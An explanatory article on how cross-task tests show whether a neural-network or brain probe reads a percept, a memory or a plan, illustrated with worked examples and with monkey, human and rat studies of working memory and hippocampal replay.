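# Telling whether a probe reads a plan, a percept or a memory in a neural network

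## What a probe reads and how a test on a second task works

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a label from the internal activity of a neural network. Machine-learning researchers train probes on the numbers inside artificial networks, while neuroscientists train them on brain recordings and call them decoders. When a probe predicts well, the activity must differ reliably between labels, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show what that difference represents in the network. For example, a probe that predicts "left" may be detecting the side of a light that is on now, the side of a light that went out two seconds ago, or the side to which a hand is about to move.

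A cross-task test is one way to narrow down whether a probe reads a plan, a percept or a memory. The experimenter trains the probe on activity from one task, then measures its accuracy, without retraining, on activity from a second task in which the three differ. Brain-imaging groups were running such tests by the mid-2000s, and researchers now run them on artificial networks too.

### Activations and the linear probe

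While an artificial network processes an input, each unit takes a numerical value called its activation. The activations of the d units in one layer at one moment make up a vector h = (h₁, …, h_d). A language model has one such vector per layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). For a brain, h holds the firing rates of neurons or, in functional MRI, the signals from voxels, which are small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons.

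A linear probe gives every unit a weight and adds up:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

A positive score means one label and a negative score the other. To fit the probe, the experimenter collects activity from many examples with known labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights and the offset b to make the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Logistic regression, a common choice, turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and finds the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability overall. With more than two labels, the weights form a matrix A, and softmax(Ah + b) gives one probability per label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used this form for 45 part-of-speech tags. A two-label probe's direction is the line along which its weights point in the space of activations.

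Accuracy means something only on examples that the experimenter held out of the fitting. With two equally common labels, chance is 50%.

The labels also need care, because nobody can see attention or a plan directly and the experimenter has to infer the label from something visible. Loriette, Amengual and Ben Hamed (2022), in *Beyond the brain-computer interface*, describe probes for the place a monkey is attending to. The experimenters trained the probes only on trials that the monkey got right, assuming that it had attended to the cued place on those trials. The probes' output on new trials showed that attention was sometimes far from the cue even when the monkey answered correctly.

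### Percept, memory and plan

Percepts, memories and plans differ in what they depend on. A percept depends on the current input, so changing the input changes the percept. A memory is information about something absent from the current input. It may be working memory, which the network's ongoing activity maintains after the input has gone, or stored knowledge, which is held in the connection weights and depends on past learning. A plan is information about a future output that is present before the output and helps cause it.

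Plans, percepts and memories can overlap in one pattern of activity, since the remembered location of a light may be what drives the hand. A single unit can also carry more than one of them. *Neuronal population coding of perceived and memorized visual features* sorts neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex into those that encode percepts, those that encode only memories and those that do both.

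Part of the definition of a plan is causal, and no probe can check that part. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) make the same distinction for neural representations in general. Calling neural activity a representation implies that it carries information and that downstream neurons use this information in a way that contributes to behaviour. Experimenters test the second claim by manipulating the activity.

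Two manipulations matter for artificial networks, activation patching and steering. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces part of the activity in one run with activity from another and checks whether the output changes to match the other run. If activity from a "right" run changes a "left" answer to "right", that activity helps to cause the answer. Researchers have tried this on language models in the middle of a rhyme. In steering, the experimenter adds a vector, often the probe's own direction, to the activity while the network runs. If larger additions push the output further towards one label, later stages of the network respond to that direction.

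### Why one task cannot separate them

Suppose a network has two units whose activity is (s, r) plus a little noise, where s is the side of a stimulus (+1 for right, −1 for left) and r is the network's planned response, with the same signs. In task A the correct response is always on the side of the stimulus, so r = s on every trial.

A probe with weights (1, 1) computes s + r, which is +2 or −2, and scores about 100%. The stimulus and the plan always have the same label in task A, so the probe gets the same score whichever one it is tested on. Any weights with a positive sum would score just as high, including (1, 0), which ignores the plan, and (0, 1), which ignores the stimulus. More trials of task A therefore wouldn't show whether a probe reads the stimulus, the plan or both.

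In task B a separate cue sets the response, so s and r are independent. On half the trials they agree, and the (1, 1) probe is right about both. On the other half s + r is zero, so the probe's output depends only on noise and has a 50% chance of being right about each. Its accuracy is therefore about 75% for the stimulus and about 75% for the response. A probe with weights (1, 0) scores 100% for the stimulus and 50% for the response.

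Because 75% is well above chance, an experimenter who scored the (1, 1) probe only against the stimulus would report that it transfers and might call it a stimulus probe. The test therefore has to score the same probe against both labels.

A localizer, a separate task that evokes only one kind of content, can give a purer probe. Passive viewing of lights would give weights (1, 0), provided that the viewer doesn't silently prepare a button press, and plain button pressing would give (0, 1). For example, *Dynamic context–based updating of object representations in the visual cortex* describes probes trained on plainly visible objects and then tested on brain responses to scenes in which the object was completely hidden. Both localizer probes would still score about 100% on task A, so the second task still has to be one in which the labels differ from each other.

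### The logic of the cross-task test

*Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) was the first paper in neuroscience to describe the method in general terms. In its example, people see or touch an apple or a banana. A probe is trained to distinguish the fruits using the brain activity evoked by seeing them, then tested on the activity evoked by touching them. The probe may fail this test even if the fruits can be distinguished within each sense, because one brain region may contain two intermingled populations of neurons, one for each sense.

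In ordinary held-out testing, the training and test trials come from the same conditions, so the probe only has to generalize across noise from trial to trial. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes a stricter measure, cross-condition generalization performance, in which the test trials come from conditions that were not used in training.

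*Testing the generalization of neural representations* (Sandhaeger and Siegel, 2023) explains the logic of this test geometrically. Subtracting the average activity for one label from the average for the other in each task gives two difference vectors, d_A and d_B. The probe transfers if these vectors point the same way, scores at chance if they are at right angles, and scores below chance if they point in opposite directions.

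The simplest case gives numbers. Suppose that every unit has independent noise of standard deviation σ, that the probe's weights lie along d_A, and that its threshold falls midway between the labels in the second task. Then

accuracy on task B = Φ(|d_B| cos θ / 2σ)

where θ is the angle between the two vectors and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With |d_B| = 4σ, accuracy is 98% at 0°, 84% at 60°, 50% at 90° and 2% at 180°. So a probe can transfer handsomely between two codes that are 60° apart. The condition about the threshold matters too: if all activity rises in the second task, the probe may give every trial the same label and score 50%, although the direction has not changed.

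| Accuracy on the second task | What it permits one to conclude | Stronger reading | Two rivals to the stronger reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above chance (transfer) | The tasks do not use wholly separate codes in the recorded activity | Both tasks use the same code for this content | Another variable goes with the label in both tasks; the recording blends separate neurons |
| At chance | This probe's direction does not detectably separate the labels in the second task | The content is absent or has a different code | The signal in the second task is weak; the probe relies on units that matter only in the first |
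| Below chance | The labels still differ along the probe's direction, with the sign reversed | The code for the content has flipped | A second variable has changed its relation to the label; a later event pushes the activity the other way |
| Above chance in one direction only | The tasks share part of a code | One task's informative units are a subset of the other's | One task's data are noisier; a second variable goes with the label in one task only |

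A small change to the worked example produces three of these rows. Suppose the network carries the response twice as strongly, so that its activity is (s, 2r). Training a probe on task A now gives weights of (1, 2) and a score of s + 4r, which always has the same sign as r. When this probe is tested for the stimulus, it is at chance in task B and wrong on every trial of a task C where the response is always on the opposite side from the stimulus. A stimulus probe trained on task B learns weights of (1, 0) and scores 100% in task A, so transfer works from B to A but not from A to B. These results differ even though the first unit carries the stimulus at the same strength in all three tasks.

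### When a probe transfers

Successful transfer rules out only a code that changes completely between the tasks. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, show this with a case where the answer was already known. Cells in the primary visual cortex do not encode the position of a striped patch independently of the stripes' orientation. A probe for position nevertheless transferred across orientations in brain scans, which would ordinarily have led to the wrong conclusion that the encoding was independent. This can happen because each voxel in a scan pools many neurons, and two separate sets of neurons can produce the same total.

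To measure how much pooling can mislead, Sandhaeger and Siegel simulated 100 neurons and blended them into ten signals. No neuron was informative for both tasks. When the patterns were unrelated across simulated participants and the neurons had no common tendency to prefer one label, 5% of the simulated experiments showed significant transfer, the rate expected by chance. The rate rose towards 100% as the patterns grew more alike across participants or the preferences became more uniform. Recording every unit of an artificial network separately avoids this problem.

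The other trap, which applies to every network, is that a probe can transfer by picking up a difference other than the intended one. Kaplan and colleagues imagine that one of two objects draws more attention both when people see it and when they hear it. A probe could then transfer from sight to sound by picking up only the difference in attention. In *Fear in the mind's eye*, participants learned to fear one of two stimuli, which they either viewed or imagined, and probes on activity in the right anterior insula transferred in both directions between viewing and imagining. The stimuli differed in both appearance and the fear attached to them, so the transfer alone does not show which difference the probes picked up.

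Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend pairing the cross-task test with a test for a drop in accuracy between the training context and the new one. If the probe transfers without a significant drop, the two contexts probably share a code, or nearly do. A significant drop without transfer suggests that the code depends on the context. They call the result inconclusive if both tests are significant or neither is.

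How large a drop is normal depends on how strong the signal is in each task. Sandhaeger and Siegel give a yardstick for measures built from squared distances between the labels. If d_A and d_B lie on the same line, their product is |d_A||d_B|, so the expected transfer is the geometric mean of the two within-task values. With values of 4 and 0.25 one should expect 1. (The formula does not hold for percentage accuracy, for which Kaplan and colleagues offer only a soft ceiling: the best accuracy within either task.)

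### When it does not

Chance accuracy on a second task is weak evidence that the two tasks are encoded differently, and later studies have contradicted several such results. Kaplan and colleagues describe a study in which Dinstein and colleagues had people make or watch the hand shapes of rock, paper, scissors. In one part of the parietal cortex, probes could tell the shapes apart when trained and tested on the same task, but not when trained on one and tested on the other. Two years later, Oosterhof and colleagues grouped voxels along the folded surface of the cortex instead of in spheres, and found transfer between performed and observed actions in that region.

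A result in face recognition also reversed when the test task changed. Dalski, Kovács and Ambrus (2022), in *No semantic information is necessary to evoke general neural signatures*, trained a probe on scalp recordings from 23 people passively viewing faces, some of which belonged to people they had met in person. In an earlier analysis, such a probe had failed on participants who had only sorted photographs of the faces. The new test used recordings from 42 such participants as they compared two faces in a matching task. The probe distinguished familiar from unfamiliar faces when both pictures showed the same person.

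A chance result on a second task is more informative when the experimenter can rule out uninteresting explanations for it. In *From photos to sketches*, a probe for natural against man-made objects did not transfer from photographs to sketches, but one trained on drawings did. The activity for sketches therefore contained the category, in a format that the photograph probe could not use. *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals* (2026) reports that probes trained on real motion performed at chance on apparent motion, and vice versa. The experimenters varied the strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small, over eight orders of magnitude without finding transfer. The choice of regularization strength therefore doesn't explain the failure, though with 11 participants the experiment could have missed a weak shared signal.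 A probe can also fail because the content moved to a new direction in the network's activity while the network was still holding it.

Accuracy reliably below chance means the probe is detecting a signal, because pure noise would leave it at 50%, but the sign reversal still needs an explanation. *Decoding violated sensory expectations from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised mice* reports a probe that could tell unexpected tones from standard ones between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds but fell below chance between 0.6 and 0.8 seconds. The unexpected tone had raised the signal and the next standard tone then lowered it, so the reversal is not evidence that the mouse brain had re-coded the unexpected tone.

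### Lopsided transfer

Imagery is the standard example of transfer that works better in one direction. Suppose imagining an object activates only some of the units that seeing it activates. A probe trained on imagery puts its weight on these shared units, which are all informative during seeing. A probe trained on seeing also puts weight on many units that only add noise during imagery.

Suppose ten units carry a signal during seeing, and one of them also carries it during imagery. The signal is ±1 in each unit that carries it, and all ten units have noise with a standard deviation of 1. A well-trained imagery probe then scores 84% on seeing, but the seeing probe scores 62% on imagery. Kaplan and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry in a real case, in which Oosterhof and colleagues found transfer from imagined to performed hand actions but not in the other direction.

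Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019) showed by simulation, in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, that a difference in noise alone can also make transfer better in one direction than the other. They built two datasets of 900 voxels with identical underlying patterns and varied only the noise. Transfer from the noisy dataset to the clean one was better than the reverse, by more than 10% when the noise levels differed greatly. Many boundaries work well on clean data, and the one found in training may be slightly off in a way that shows only on noisy data. A boundary learned from noisy data usually falls within the wide range that works on clean data.

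In another simulation, van den Hurk and Op de Beeck made one dataset's informative voxels a subset of the other's. When the subset was small (20%), transfer was better from the subset to the full set than in the other direction, even at equal noise. This makes imagery results hard to interpret. Imagery usually gives the weaker signal, so the subset explanation and the noise explanation both predict better transfer from imagery to seeing. They accept the subset explanation only if the noise levels are about equal.

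The noise rule has an apparent exception. Kaplan and colleagues cite native Portuguese speakers for whom probes trained on Portuguese and tested on English, their weaker language, did slightly better than probes trained and tested the other way. Kaplan and colleagues want experimenters to report both directions, as do Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, who would use the better direction to decide whether any overlap exists. That seems fair for that limited question, as long as the report includes the worse direction too.

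### What a probe's score needs beside it

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang used a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point gain on parts of speech may just reflect a greater ability to memorize.

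One objection to reading control accuracy this way is that it doesn't come from the probe alone. The activations carry the identity of each word, and the random tags depend on that identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, so that labels which take a complicated probe or many examples to extract need more bits.

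Recent papers still use control labels, and they design them to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs. On the parity task, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real ones scored at least 99.97%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat the second control.

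The other baseline is a probe on the raw input. Hewitt and Liang observe that if a representation loses nothing of the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. So the experimenter trains the same kind of probe on the pixels or words and compares the two probes' accuracy. For a claimed memory, the probe on the current input should fail, because that input no longer contains what is remembered. For a claimed plan, the comparison shows how much of the future output is predictable from the input alone. In task A, a probe trained only on the stimulus would predict the response on every trial.

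## People and monkeys: remembering a stimulus or preparing a response

Many classic experiments on working memory have the same flaw as task A. A monkey sees a light flash at one place on a screen, waits a few seconds, and then moves its eyes to where the light was. Neurons in its prefrontal cortex stay active during the wait, but the monkey is about to look at the same place it remembers, so the activity could encode a memory or a plan. Takeda and Funahashi separated the two by training monkeys to look 90° away from the light. As a population, the prefrontal neurons first encoded the direction of the light and later, in the same trial, the direction of the eye movement, as described in *Neural Evidence for Different Types of Position Coding Strategies* (Purg, Starc and colleagues, 2022).

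Henderson, Rademaker and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible utilization of spatial- and motor-based codes*, separated memory from plan by varying what participants knew about the response. Six people did the task in an MRI scanner. On each trial, a white dot appeared for half a second somewhere on an invisible circle, and they had to remember its position for about 16 seconds. Then a disk appeared, half light grey and half dark grey, and they pressed a button with the left or right index finger to show which half covered the dot's position.

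Early in the wait, participants saw a coloured cue and then a preview of a disk. The cue indicated whether the preview would be informative. On informative trials the preview was identical to the final disk, so after seeing it participants could forget the dot and remember only "left" or "right". On uninformative trials the final disk had a random orientation, so they couldn't know which button to press until it appeared. Participants took 0.57 seconds on average to answer on informative trials, with 94% accuracy, and 1.08 seconds on uninformative trials, with 90% accuracy. They evidently used the preview to choose a button in advance.

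Henderson and colleagues paired every part of the circle with every range of disk orientations across trials, so the dot's position alone did not predict the button. They also swapped the fingers assigned to light and dark grey between scanning sessions. This made the labels for position and finger independent, like s and r in task B.

### Three training tasks

Henderson and colleagues also had the same people do three other tasks in the scanner, which they used to train probes.

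In the first task, participants remembered a dot's position for 12 seconds and then moved a second dot around the circle to match it. The second dot started at a random place, so they couldn't plan their button presses while they waited. In the second task, they had nothing to remember and watched the central fixation point for changes in brightness while wedges of black-and-white checkerboard flickered at 24 positions around the circle. In the third task, they pressed a button with the left or right index finger as soon as the fixation point changed colour, and the finger assigned to each colour changed from run to run.

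Henderson and colleagues used the first two tasks to train probes for remembered and seen position. For each, they divided the circle into eight segments, trained four linear probes to tell opposite segments apart, and averaged the probes' accuracy. They used the third task to train a probe for the finger.

During the wait in the main task, the remembered-position probe was most accurate in the early visual areas and became less accurate further along the visual pathway. It was at chance in the motor, premotor and somatosensory cortex. In most visual areas, it was more accurate on uninformative trials, when people still needed the dot's position. There was no such difference just after the dot appeared, before people knew which kind of trial it was. The difference emerged about 5 to 6 seconds after the preview and lasted until the final disk.

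The checkerboard probe also transferred to both kinds of trial, and again did better on uninformative ones. It was trained only on brain activity recorded while people looked at patterns, yet it decoded where a dot had been several seconds after the dot disappeared. So the visual cortex held the memory in a format close to that of a percept.

The finger probe transferred to motor, premotor and somatosensory cortex, but only on informative trials. Participants were keeping their fingers still at the time, but activity in these areas already resembled activity during a press with the finger they would need. When Henderson and colleagues trained finger probes on the main task, they found the same pattern in these three areas and chance accuracy in every visual area.

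### Less information or another format

The position probe was less accurate on informative trials. The visual cortex may have held less information about the dot, or it may have held just as much in a format the probe could not use. The second explanation was a serious possibility because the remembered-position task was more like the uninformative trials than the informative ones. In both that task and the uninformative trials, people could not yet prepare a response, so they had to keep the position itself in mind.

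To decide between these explanations, Henderson and colleagues trained new probes separately on informative and uninformative trials, then tested each probe on other trials from the same condition. This lets a probe learn whatever format its condition uses. If the visual cortex had held the same amount of information in a different format on informative trials, the probes should have scored about equally in the two conditions. The difference remained, and the researchers concluded that the visual cortex held less information about position when people could prepare the button press.

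Retraining can recover a new format only if the format is consistent across trials and a linear probe can use it. If a participant remembered the dot one way on some trials and another way on the rest, the retrained probe would also lose accuracy, even if no information was lost on any single trial. The control therefore makes a simple change of format unlikely but does not rule out a mixture of formats.

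Henderson and colleagues also checked whether people were less alert on informative trials. They trained probes to predict the orientation of the preview disk, which people saw in both conditions, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the conditions. A general drop in alertness should have lowered accuracy for the disk as well as for the remembered dot.

### Leftover memories and slight movements

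On informative trials, the position probe stayed above chance in the early visual cortex, although people no longer needed the position. Henderson and colleagues suggest that participants may have missed the cue on some trials and kept remembering the dot, or that the visual cortex may keep some information about position whether or not it is needed. A full memory on a few trials and a weak one on all of them can produce the same accuracy when averaged over trials.

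The result in the motor areas has a different weakness. Participants could have tensed a finger or pressed slightly harder on the button box before the final disk appeared. Henderson and colleagues told them not to move until then and watched for visible finger movements, but electrical recordings from the finger muscles would be needed to rule out activity too slight to see. The researchers argue that such activity would not change their interpretation much, since it could be part of how people keep an action in mind. But it would matter for telling a plan from a percept, because if a finger was already pressing lightly, the probe in the somatosensory cortex might have been detecting the feeling of pressure.

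The sample was also small, and three of the six participants belonged to the research group, although Henderson and colleagues report that the effects were reliable in each person. Purg and colleagues provide some independent support from two experiments, which analysed data from 23 and 37 people. Participants remembered a position and then moved a disk to it with a joystick. The disk started either at the centre of the screen, which let people plan the movement, or at a random place, which made any plan misleading. Motor and premotor areas were more active when people could plan, and parietal areas were more active when they could not. Purg and colleagues measured overall activity and the connections between regions without training probes across tasks, so their results support the division between areas but provide little evidence about the format of the information.

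### Eye movements that look like memories

People often move their eyes slightly according to what they are remembering, so a probe that seems to read a memory from the visual cortex can be picking up eye movements instead. Mostert, Albers and colleagues (2018), in *Eye Movement-Related Confounds in Neural Decoding of Visual Working Memory Representations*, found this problem in their own magnetoencephalography (MEG) data. MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Participants saw a striped patch at one of three orientations for about a fifth of a second, then spent the next eight seconds either remembering it or mentally rotating it.

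When people only had to remember the patch, a probe trained on this task gave the correct orientation a probability of about 37% throughout the wait, against 33% by chance. This looked like a lasting visual memory. Mostert and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe on only the horizontal and vertical position of the eyes and found a similar pattern, though it fell just short of statistical significance. Participants had shifted their gaze along the stripes by an average of only 0.23°. When they mentally rotated the patch, their gaze followed the imagined orientation for about the first 60°.

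Mostert and colleagues describe three ways in which such small movements can affect a probe:

- The front of the eyeball has a positive charge and the back a negative one, so MEG sensors pick up its rotation directly.
- A shift in gaze moves the image of the fixation dot across the retina, which changes activity in the visual cortex.
- Brain areas that control the eyes encode where they are pointing.

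The first is specific to electrical and magnetic recordings, but the other two could affect an MRI experiment as well.

To address this, they trained the probe on a localizer, in which participants watched striped patches while doing a task at the fixation point. Eye position during the localizer did not predict the orientation of the patches. The probe trained on this activity detected the remembered orientation for little more than a second after the patch appeared. Most of the apparent eight-second memory could therefore have come from eye position. The visual memory may still have lasted longer in a different format from a percept.

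Telling people to keep their eyes still does not solve the problem. Linde-Domingo and Spitzer (2023), in *Geometry of visuospatial working memory information in miniature gaze patterns*, gave 41 people real-time feedback to discourage them from looking away from the fixation point. Gaze shifts of less than 1° still carried reliable information about the orientation they were remembering. In *Linking Cognitive Integrity to Working Memory Dynamics in the Aging Human Brain*, probes trained on gaze direction predicted a remembered location during a one-second wait, although participants were told to fixate.

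For Henderson and colleagues' experiment, this makes the checkerboard probe more convincing than the remembered-position probe. If people's eyes drifted towards the remembered dot in both memory tasks, the remembered-position probe could have transferred by detecting the drift. The checkerboard task gave them a reason to keep looking at the centre. (Language models have no obvious equivalent of such a localizer.)

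### A colour code shared between tasks

*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) used transfer between tasks to separate a percept from a plan in two monkeys. The monkeys saw an object that varied in shape and colour and reported its category by looking at one of four targets. Depending on the task, either shape or colour determined the correct target.

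| Task | Feature that mattered | Correct eye movements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape task | Shape | "Bunny": upper left; "tee": lower right |
| Colour task 1 | Colour | Green: upper left; red: lower right |
| Colour task 2 | Colour | Green: lower left; red: upper right |

In each colour task, the colour determines the correct eye movement, so a colour probe trained and tested on the same task could be detecting the planned movement. Tafazoli and colleagues therefore trained a colour probe on colour task 2 and tested it on colour task 1, using recordings from 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex. The probe transferred from about 65 milliseconds after the object appeared, and a probe trained on colour task 1 also transferred to colour task 2. Because the two tasks required different movements, they concluded that the probes were detecting colour.

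The difference in movements alone is not enough to support that conclusion. Red required a movement to the right in both tasks and green a movement to the left, so a probe for the horizontal part of the movement could also have transferred. The timing makes this less likely, because the shared colour signal appeared 63 milliseconds before the shared response signal. The weak colour signal in the shape task, where shape rather than colour determined the movement, also generalized between that task and colour task 1. Tafazoli and colleagues report further controls for movement.

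Tafazoli and colleagues tested the response signal in the same way. A probe trained on the direction of the eye movement in the shape task transferred to colour task 1, where the monkeys made the same movements in response to colour instead of shape. On individual trials of colour task 1, the strength of the colour signal predicted the later strength of the response signal, but only for the diagonal the monkeys were using in that task. These results fit a process in which the prefrontal cortex turns a percept into a plan, but they did not alter the colour signal to see whether the movement changed.

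How well the colour probe transferred depended on the brain region and on when in the block it was tested. It transferred less well in the frontal eye fields, parietal cortex and inferior temporal cortex. In the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, colour probes worked within a task but did not transfer between tasks. The monkeys had to work out from rewards which task they were doing. In blocks of colour task 1 where their previous task on that diagonal had been the shape task, the shared colour probe's accuracy rose from 64% around trial 40 to 69% around trial 110. A test early in the block would therefore have underestimated how much the two colour tasks shared.

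### From planning to execution

A person can also plan what to do before knowing which muscles to use. Alejandro, Ikink and colleagues (2026), in *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution*, looked for such plans by training a probe on planning and testing it on execution. Fifty people learned to translate pairs of coloured shapes into codes of four symbols, such as "# & & #". In the scanner they saw a pair of shapes, then a blank screen for 4.5 to 7.5 seconds, and then two buttons labelled "#" and "&" for entering the code. The positions of the labels varied at random, so nobody could plan particular finger movements during the blank period. People made the first press faster when the blank period had been longer, which suggests they used the time to prepare the code.

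Alejandro and colleagues trained the probe on trials with one set of shapes to distinguish two codes during the blank period. They then tested it while people entered the same codes after seeing different shapes. A probe that depended on the appearance of the shapes or on particular finger movements should have failed.

In their main analysis, which they had registered in advance, Alejandro and colleagues found no region where the probe transferred after they corrected for the number of places tested. With a less strict, uncorrected threshold, they found three, including one in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. They call these decoding results exploratory.

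A second analysis gave stronger evidence that the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex represents the code during planning. Its activity patterns during planning were more alike when different shapes stood for the same code, and this result survived correction. However, the analysis used no activity from execution, so the claim that the same representation carries over into execution still rests mainly on the exploratory result.

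Even if the probe transferred reliably, it might not have found a plan. Participants could have remembered the four symbols by silently repeating them, both during the blank period and while entering them. A probe for the remembered symbols would then transfer from planning to execution just as well as a probe for a plan.

### Plans that form while people are still looking

Boettcher, Gresch and colleagues (2021), in *Output planning at the input stage in visual working memory*, found that people can begin both storing a stimulus and preparing their response within a second. This makes memories harder to separate from plans than if people prepared the response later. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of two groups of 25 people. On each trial, a colour cue indicated which of two tilted bars to remember. Participants later reproduced that bar's tilt, using the left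 hand if it leaned left and the right hand if it leaned right.

The side of the screen where the bar appeared was independent of its tilt, so Boettcher and colleagues could track memory of its location separately from preparation of the hand. They compared the two sides of the scalp, without training a probe. When someone prepares to use a hand, rhythmic activity between 8 and 30 cycles per second weakens over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the brain. This motor signal peaked 400 to 800 milliseconds after the bars appeared, alongside the signal for the bar's location over the visual cortex, whether people would respond after two seconds or four. When participants watched the same kinds of bars with no task, only the visual signal appeared.

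In the second experiment, participants had to press buttons with both hands for an unrelated task during the wait. The signal for the hand they would need later appeared before this task, disappeared during it and returned afterwards. In both experiments, participants responded faster on trials where the early signal was stronger, even when the response came more than six seconds later.

A probe trained on a memory task like this one could learn the memory and the plan together, just as the (1, 1) probe learned s and r. Testing soon after the stimulus would not avoid the problem, because the plan can be present within half a second.

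The disappearance of the hand signal also makes a negative result harder to interpret. A probe tested during the unrelated task might have found no sign of the plan, even though the signal returned a few seconds later. Similarly, in Henderson and colleagues' MRI recordings, information about the finger faded to chance just before the final disk appeared, yet participants still responded faster than on trials where they could not plan.

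## Rats replaying routes: past journeys or coming ones

In Henderson and colleagues' experiment, the memory concerned a dot and the plan a finger, so each had its own localizer. A route that a rat remembers is harder to tell apart from one it is about to run, because both are sequences of places and the same cells represent both.

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain structure that memory and navigation depend on. Each place cell fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field, so a run across a room activates a series of cells in order. When the rat stops, the cells often fire in such a sequence again, compressed into about a tenth of a second. Neuroscientists call this replay. It also happens during sleep and tends to coincide with sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of fast oscillation in the hippocampus.

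### Reading a route from a rat that is standing still

Experimenters decode replay with a cross-task test. They train a decoder on neural activity recorded while a rat runs, then apply it to activity recorded while the rat pauses. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) used this test in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*.

1. While the rat ran, they measured each cell's average firing rate at every place. Call the rate of cell i at place x fᵢ(x).
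2. They assumed that cells fire independently and at random around these rates. If cell i fires nᵢ spikes in a window of τ seconds, the probability that the activity stands for place x is then proportional to ∏ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ · e^(−τ Σ fᵢ(x)).
3. They checked the formula on the moving rat, using windows of 250 milliseconds, and it tracked the rat's position accurately.
4. They looked for bursts of firing while the rat was still, and applied the same formula in windows of 20 milliseconds.
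5. They counted a burst as a route if the decoded place moved in small steps (under 20 cm each) and ended at least 40 cm from where it began.

The logarithm of the expression in step 2 is Σ nᵢ log fᵢ(x) − τ Σ fᵢ(x), which is a weighted sum of spike counts plus an offset. So the method is a linear probe with one label per place, except that its weights come from the firing-rate maps instead of from training to minimize errors.

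Suppose cell A fires 10 times a second at a feeder and once a second at a door, and cell B does the opposite. A window with one spike from A and none from B favours the feeder over the door by 10 to 1. If B fires in the next window and A doesn't, the odds reverse. The probe then reads a step from the feeder to the door, wherever the rat is.

We cannot score this probe in the usual way, because a resting rat is not travelling any route and so the second task has no correct labels. Pfeiffer and Foster instead shuffled the data, swapping the cells' identities or shifting their place fields, and counted how often the probe still produced a smooth route. All 2,028 of the routes they had decoded passed this test. The routes lasted 104 milliseconds on average, and the longest covered about two metres.

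This kind of transfer rules out a percept of the rat's current location, at least when the decoded place is somewhere else, but the activity could still reflect a memory or a plan.

### Routes to a remembered well

In Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment, four rats searched for chocolate milk in a two-metre square arena with 36 small wells. The milk alternated between a "home" well, which changed only from day to day, and a well chosen at random. The rats took much shorter paths to the home well than to the random ones, so they evidently remembered where it was. No random well repeated in the first 19 trials, so every trip home in that period went from a new starting point to the same well.

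When a rat paused away from home, the decoded routes ended at the home well more often than anywhere else in the arena. Pfeiffer and Foster compared these routes with the rat's real paths by drawing circles of increasing size around the rat and measuring the angle between the decoded route and the real path where they crossed each circle. The angles clustered near zero for the path the rat ran next and were much more spread out for the path it had just run. The decoded routes matched the future path in the first 19 trials too. They also matched the future path better than the direction the rat was facing, so the probe was not simply reading the view ahead.

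When the rat went somewhere other than home, the decoded routes matched that path, and the home well appeared in them less. Pfeiffer and Foster concluded that the sequences reflect a flexible planning mechanism.

### Eight arms and a goal that moves

The home well was the rat's next destination, but it was also the one place that had kept giving rewards all day. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, designed a task to separate where a rat was about to go from where it had been rewarded. Four rats worked in a maze with eight arms, only one of which, the goal arm, gave a large reward at any time. On each trial the rat visited a home port, held its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds, and then chose an arm. After the goal arm had given its reward 4 to 15 times, the goal moved to another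 arm without any signal, and the rat had to search again.

Between 35% and 47% of each rat's ripples contained replay of a part of the maze the rat was not in. Gillespie and colleagues looked at these replays before the rat chose an arm, starting with search trials on which the last arm, the next arm and the previous goal were all different. By chance, each of the eight arms would account for 12.5% of the replays. The previous goal accounted for about 20%, and the arm the rat had just visited accounted for far less than 12.5%. The next arm was replayed slightly more often than chance in two rats, but not reliably more often in the other two.

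The pattern was nearly the same once the rats had found the goal and were returning to it trial after trial, so it does not seem to be explained by the fact that a searching rat may have no plan to replay. Replay of the current goal became reliably more common only after about five rewards there. Replay of an old goal persisted after at least two further changes of goal, although the rats stopped favouring the old goal within a few trials.

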